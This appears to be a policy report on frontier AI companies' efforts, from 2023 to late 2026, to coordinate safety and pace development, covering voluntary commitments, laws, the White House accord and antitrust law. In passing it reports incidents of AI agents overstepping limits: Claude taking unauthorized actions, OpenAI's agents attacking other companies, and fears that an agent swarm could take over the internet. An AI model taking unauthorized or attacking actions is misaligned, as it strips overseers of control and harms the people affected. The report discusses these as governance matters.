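| Pause letter, March 2023 | No leading laboratory | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | A "verifiable" pause, but nobody named to verify it |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven, later 16 | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Each company stops if it cannot contain a risk that it has itself defined as intolerable | None, though anyone can see whether a company has published a framework |
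| White House accord, September 2026 | Six | None | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company |

### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include all key developers, and governments were to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

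More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory agreed to one. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, thought a pause could not work without government involvement. In May he announced that Google was training Gemini. In December the company said Gemini outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Musk signed the letter in the same month he set up xAI.

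The proposed limit would have hurt OpenAI most, because Google and Anthropic could have kept training until they matched GPT-4 while OpenAI waited. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful, so the race might have become more dangerous after six months unless the new protocols were ready by then. The letter did not explain what would happen if the protocols were not ready.

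### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Several of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same matters.

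Two years later, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had published nothing to show it kept the promise. Some of the 11 may guard their weights well, but a rival deciding whether to trust them would have had no more evidence of this than the researchers did.

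The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 included companies that have never belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

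This last promise is the closest rivals have come to a joint limit on pace. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides when it has reached them, so one could stop while the others continued.

By early 2026, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August, six weeks after launching Grok 4. Mistral still had none in July 2026. The deadline, which anyone could check, probably pushed some large companies to write down their policies.

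It is harder to establish whether companies then did what the frameworks required. British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause also seems to conflict with what it signed in Seoul. Nobody has the authority to decide whether either company broke its commitments.

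### What the law now requires

Some of these promises have become legal duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

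A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign must still follow the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Lawfare, both laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, although start-ups dispute that the exemption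 for smaller companies spares them the work.

These laws set a common minimum that companies must keep to even if a rival stops, which is more than any voluntary agreement has achieved. But the American minimum is low, because SB 53 largely holds a company to a framework it wrote itself, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a developer valued at more than $1 trillion. None of the three laws limits how fast a developer may advance.

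The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in August to discuss rules for frontier models. Under the resulting framework, companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). If every developer used all 30 days, the framework would create a short common delay. But companies can decline to take part, and because the capability threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models should be tested.

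### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI systems to create better ones. As with the Asilomar principles, signing did not commit the signers' employers. But the signers put into practice Shahar Avin's idea from 2017 that researchers who are hard to replace can make demands.

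Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, one of those employers made a similar demand. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The employees' letter may have influenced him, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that same week. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's fear that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

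Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace its progress, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's motives, reports that Demis Hassabis agreed too. The heads of four leading developers had never before publicly backed a slowdown within a few hours of each other. They did not agree on how much to slow down or when to start. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also a major customer for Musk's data centres.

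ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that under the plan, the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and governments and leading laboratories would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that can improve themselves would be hardest. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

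Only the first step produced quick results. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with some. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

Amodei takes such episodes as evidence for what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads to others through competition for staff, customers and favourable press. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also races to build more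 powerful AI in order to lead by example, which leads its rivals to go faster.

Both effects can be real, and they affect the three forms of cooperation differently. A company can copy a visible and fairly inexpensive practice, such as giving evaluators workspace, without losing its place in the market, but it would lose ground to competitors by slowing down. A race to the top is therefore much less likely to lead to a joint limit on pace.

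### The White House accord

On 29 September, Pichai, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the accord covers the frontier models that companies train now, whether or not they surpass people. President Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

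Mascellino sets out the four layers of controls and audits that the signatories said companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
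3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls similarly, separating the people who run a control from those who check it. The arrangement addresses a real weakness, since the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring were writing to executives who wanted to release on time. Under the accord, an internal team with the same worry would also report to board members who do not run the launch, though that would help only if the board members were prepared to delay it.

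Basu describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light, so it has little room to specify how strict the controls should be. The signatories left that to later talks, promising to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could matter because they include xAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

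Neither the government nor the other signatories can penalise a company that ignores the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Amodei called it only "a start". The audit reports go to each company's own board, so they don't show a company whether its rivals are keeping their word. The accord also leaves each company free to choose its speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

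The signatories had in effect accepted outside scrutiny, the first part of Amodei's September plan, but not the part about pace. Diplomacy with China that week had a similar result. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, but the two countries did not agree to limit the pace of development.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

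On 30 November, in the second of his two essays, Amodei asked lawmakers to do what the accord had not. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. His outline for a federal law has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
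- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outsiders the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing.** The government could block training or deployment when a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety and security.

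The speed limit, the newest idea, addresses recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei sees this as a spectrum. At one end are routine tasks that models have helped with for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model might build its own successor, which would then build the next, without humans understanding or controlling the process. To keep companies away from that end, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

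A developer that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to enhance later frontier models until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May with the longer period. Staff would have those weeks to look for flaws before the model influenced the next generation, and each further generation would bring another wait. The rule would be fairly easy to apply equally to every company, although an inspector would need inside access to check compliance.

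Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait for the AI Futures Project. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, along with caps on the computing power companies devote to AI research. He would prefer to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

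Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei rejects the idea that complying with such a law should shield a company from lawsuits over harm it has caused.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They pointed to perplexity as a measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

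Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester feeds the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability that it gave to each piece that actually came next. If there are N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the four pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the model's perplexity is 4. Its uncertainty is, on average, that of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave every piece a probability of 1/2 would score 2. An agreement might forbid any company to go below some score until it had demonstrated certain safeguards.

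This is attractive because a developer can calculate one number using few resources, before it turns the model into a product. Amodei's waiting period limits how fast companies move from one model to the next, whereas OpenAI's proposal limits how far they go before proving they can do so safely. Both are joint limits on pace, and the industry could adopt both, though OpenAI's would need rivals to agree on the measure.

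Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could respect the limit while its models grew more powerful.

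Even honest companies could produce scores that can't be compared. If another developer's software divided the same passage into two pieces instead of four, and its model gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, the perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Rivals would therefore need to use a common unit, such as the character, and a common set of passages that none of them had used in training. Standards bodies regularly solve such problems. The shift towards reinforcement learning is a more fundamental problem, and a limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do.

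Kaplan cooperated in a small way by publishing the figures. They give competitors some idea of who is ahead, which Armstrong and colleagues would consider dangerous. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need this kind of information to hold one another to a safe pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic were at least discussing such a pace.

### What Anthropic is holding back

In his November essay, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic had already taken alone, without waiting for either proposal to take effect. Some headlines confused two of these steps, one about releasing finished models and the other about training the next model.

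Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause ends when the company has better systems for flagging harm, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) identifies these systems as misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm.

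The hold is narrower than a pause on all releases. It does not affect models that customers already use, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out three weeks before the essay. A hold on general release would also still let Anthropic give selected customers access, as it did with Mythos earlier in the year. The reports mention no date and no score that the classifiers must reach, so Anthropic decides when they are good enough. The other two treat the hold as current, but Rojas describes it in the past tense, which leaves some doubt about whether it is still in force. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

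The second step is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve its alignment work and better protect its model weights. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

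Lifland, by contrast, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic may reach the market weeks late, which matters to its sales, without delaying the field as a whole by nearly as much. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

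A third measure may do more over time. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. This is a short trial of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. Lifland estimated that continuing the practice throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

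Anthropic has also moved staff to alignment and security. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already transferred dozens of technical employees when Amodei wrote his essay and was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came largely from the teams that train its models and make them run efficiently. The transfers reduce the company's capacity to race for as long as these employees stay in their new jobs, unlike a delay with a fixed end date.

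None of these steps depended on what a rival did, so they were the kind of unilateral action that Anthropic's policy had moved away from in February. But a six-week delay gives up only part of the company's position, and Anthropic has not promised to repeat it.

### What the companies gave up and what they released

Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI by the end of September. In the same months, they and some of their competitors continued to launch products.

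| Company | Costly steps in autumn 2026 | Some of what it released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run; held back general release of more advanced models; moved staff to safety work | Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI | Paused some training; withheld GPT-6.1 Astra; postponed its listing | A personal assistant and other products in September, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November |
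| Google | No comparable step announced | Regular updates to Gemini |
| Meta | No comparable step announced | Muse Wonder, its most capable model family, in October |

One of OpenAI's seemingly large sacrifices, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, was short-lived. Its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that it replaced the model with a newer version within about two months. Customers lost access to one model for a while, and OpenAI kept competing for the lead. Withholding GPT-6.1 may still have been right if OpenAI used the time to fix what was wrong with it.

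Some of Anthropic's restraint came earlier. On 1 September, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported a pause that followed the company's own incidents. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record in October by listing costly choices, including holding back Mythos for four months and refusing business from firms under Chinese control.

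Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay in November. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but it does not support the idea that they would punish a company for six weeks of caution. They might react differently if a rival used those weeks to take its customers.

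These steps also differ from what Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis seemed to endorse in September. Each company decided separately when and why to delay, and none made its delay conditional on a rival's restraint. OpenAI withheld a model after its agents had attacked other companies. Two months later, Anthropic postponed a training run, which it plans to start in January. No competitor has announced that it will also wait.

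## Is cooperation between rivals lawful and desirable?

The companies that held back models or training runs in the autumn of 2026 each acted alone, which was legally safe. Under American and European competition law, rivals may usually share safety findings and agree on minimum standards, but agreeing to delay products could be illegal, even if the purpose is safety. Critics also doubt that joint limits are desirable, arguing that they protect the leading companies, help China or careless developers, and weaken competition that might otherwise reward safety.

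### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

Competition protects customers because a seller that raises its prices or stops improving its product loses business to others. Sellers can escape this pressure if they all agree to produce less. Holyoak, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the example of Standard Oil in a speech on antitrust and AI. In 1882 a lawyer for the company created a trust that let 14 refining companies jointly decide how much oil to produce and what to charge. Companies in sugar, cotton and several other trades did the same, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".

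An agreement among AI companies to slow development is similar in form to an agreement among oil producers to limit output. Customers would wait longer for better products, whatever the companies' motives.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two main tests that American courts apply to such agreements. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are normally illegal *per se*, so a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good reason. Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue.

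Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose several companies jointly postponed a model, and 40 million subscribers each lost $5 worth of service. The loss would be $200 million and the award would be $600 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement even if it would probably survive in court.

### The legal risk of each form of cooperation

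| Form of cooperation | Usually safe | Risky | Test a US court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Jailbreaks, test methods, accounts of accidents | Release dates, prices, product plans | Rule of reason |
| Shared standards | An open minimum that any company may exceed | A standard that shuts out newcomers or caps what members may offer | Rule of reason |
| Joint limit on pace | Each company decides alone to wait | Companies promise one another to stop training or releasing models | Possibly illegal per se |

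Most safety information has little to do with prices or sales, so companies can exchange it at low risk. The risk is greater when they test each other's unreleased models, because the tester also learns what its rival will soon sell. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them, and this may cover some of what they share through the Frontier Model Forum.

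The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also gives some protection to companies that set standards or do joint research. Courts must judge research ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason. If the members notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. Joint tests for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a joint pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell.

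The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead assessed four versions of the scheme:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement, so the risk is low.
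- **A contract.** The companies promise one another to pause. A court could treat this as a plain restriction of output, illegal per se.
- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- **A legal requirement.** Companies that pause because the law compels them to do not violate antitrust law.

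OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it falls between a voluntary pause and a contract. OpenAI could stop on its own, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent, and their arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

The companies would want to defend a pause on safety grounds, but a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes that difficult. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but would not rely on it.

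Antitrust law treats sports leagues more leniently because nobody can hold a contest without agreed rules. A hockey league can therefore require helmets with much less legal risk than AI companies would face if they agreed to delay a launch, since those companies can sell their products without any agreement.

Felstead also points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for defectors that make a pause effective help a prosecutor prove an agreement existed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold one another to a safe pace only if they can see and respond to one another's actions. A secret or vague understanding would be harder to prosecute but much less likely to last.

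### European law

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product. They would find it harder to show that they had to delay together rather than each do the extra tests alone.

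A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. Felstead quotes its reasoning that such cooperation is most useful when the partners contribute complementary skills. But competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and the leading AI developers together probably exceed that. The exemption also does not cover agreements to limit output.

A European case about diesel cars shows why regulators don't automatically trust technical cooperation between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, though all three were able to do so. An agreement on a minimum standard would have left each company free to do better. AI companies that agree on a standard for safety tests run the same legal risk if they also agree,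 even informally, that nobody will go beyond it.

The EU's AI Act is a safer route to a common minimum standard, because it binds all developers of the most powerful models without requiring them to agree among themselves.

### Requests for guidance and an exemption

Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC instead withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for agreements very unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, urged them to cover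 standards and safety testing for AI.

A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review". The department may reply that it does not intend to sue or that it will, or it may decline to say. A ProMarket article on cooperation over cyber defence recommended this procedure as a safeguard against a coalition turning into a cartel. But a favourable reply states only the department's present intention and does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

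Several people have therefore asked Congress for an antitrust exemption. A May 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute would have let companies exchange "information or assistance" to deal with the risks of frontier models. This wording would protect warnings and joint tests, but it is doubtful whether a joint delay counts as assistance. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption during work on that year's defence bill. Congress does not appear to have enacted any exemption by early December.

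The request became more controversial once it covered a slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Three days later, Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The administration criticized the bid, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

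By 21 September, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down AI, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Based on the public facts, the case looks hard to win. The chief executives had publicly endorsed a slower pace but had not settled when or by how much, and American courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement. Even so, the companies have to pay for a defence, and their lawyers will probably be more cautious about the next joint statement.

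The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, reports antitrust experts' answers to whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome official guidance. One said industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another said the agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and could then use any other social goal to excuse a cartel. The Chamber represents businesses and published selected answers without names or numbers, so they are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

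It is unclear how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. Felstead argues that fear of lawsuits keeps developers from working together more closely, but names no project that a company abandoned for this reason. Apparently no AI developer had asked for a business review by 2025, although any could have. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint limit on pace, but it is a weak reason for not sharing a jailbreak or publishing a test.

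### Would limits protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes rules that serve the companies they should restrain. A large company can gain from strict rules if smaller ones cannot afford them. A safety department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million. Ferguson made a similar charge in September, saying that AI companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers.

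Amodei replied to earlier accusations of this kind by noting that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic also says it would prefer a limit on pace that slows only the most capable models and lets developers who are catching up continue.

Whether a limit helps the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability scale and a challenger's model scores 60. If a rule allowed every company to improve its model by 10% a year, the models would reach about 133 and 80 after three years, widening the gap from 40 points to 53. If the rule instead set a ceiling of 110 until a developer proved its safeguards, the challenger could catch up while the leader waited. OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's preference for slowing only the best models are both closer to a ceiling. They would hurt the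 leaders more than a rule that fixed everyone's rate of progress.

Anthropic's history also only partly supports the accusation of self-interest. The pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have held OpenAI back while Anthropic caught up, yet Anthropic did not agree to it. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He thinks that by 2026 researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. His argument is reasonable, though he makes it while leading a company that is now ahead.

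Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, draws a different conclusion from Anthropic's lead. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, so he does not want AI companies to police themselves. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published in his own newsletter, adds that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Sacks and Karpf distrust the same companies, but Karpf wants enforceable public rules.

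The charge of capture is most convincing against an antitrust exemption that would let a few companies meet privately and set their own limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for such an exemption "a ruse". The charge is weaker against a law with public hearings, an independent regulator and an exemption for small companies, though large companies would still lobby over its details.

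### Why worried companies don't simply slow down alone

Employees at Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle persuade their own company to stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed this among the first criticisms of the July letter from AI company employees. Similarly, Karpf observed in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI delayed its own listing that month.

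The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had already written in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society more time to decide what to do. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The theory of races supports this reply up to a point. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer still helps, but it achieves only about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. A developer that slows down alone faces hardly any antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. American law therefore favours the kind of restraint that is least effective in most models of a race.

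The objection is also much stronger for ordinary safety work than for a pause. A company does not need its rivals' consent to give testers six weeks, publish a report on time or listen to employees who say monitoring is poor. None of these steps would take it out of the race, and some would take few resources. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Companies that ask for a collective solution are more believable if they have already done what they can alone.

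### China and less careful developers

A slowdown may give the lead to whoever does not take part. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that the United States should speed up its own innovation and slow its geopolitical rivals. Amodei shares part of this concern. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is one reason he opposes stopping development altogether.

His answer is to give up only part of the lead. If American developers were nine months ahead of Chinese ones and jointly took three extra months for safety work, they would still be six months ahead. He also wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports so that the lead lasts longer. This works once or twice, but each further delay shrinks the lead, and nobody knows exactly how large it is. The plan also depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed. They might speed up if they saw a chance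 to win, but those that train their models on the outputs of American ones would have less to copy if American releases slowed.

Export controls may also make China less willing to negotiate. Any agreement on pace would need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

Within the United States, the same worry applies to developers such as xAI and Meta, which score far below Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. If only the most careful companies slowed down, less careful ones could take the lead and set the pace. A law binding every American developer would solve this part of the problem, but a voluntary agreement would not, because the least careful developer would have the most to gain by staying out.

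### How competition might reward safety

If customers and staff prefer careful companies, competition can raise standards and rivals may need fewer agreements. This is the idea behind Amodei's "race to the top". Amodei stresses that he does not mean a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, good practice spreads in several ways:

- **Hiring.** Skilled researchers choose a company because of a responsible practice. The companies they turn down hear about it and copy the practice so as not to lose more candidates.
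- **Customers and the press.** Buyers sometimes favour the more careful company in the same way, and journalists compare competitors with it.
- **Imitation.** A company publishes a new safety method, and others adopt it because someone else has already paid for the research and shown that it works.

His main evidence is the messages that Anthropic's recruits sent to companies they had turned down. He says a few of these were usually enough to interest a rival in a practice. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without a plan, which leads people to underestimate it.

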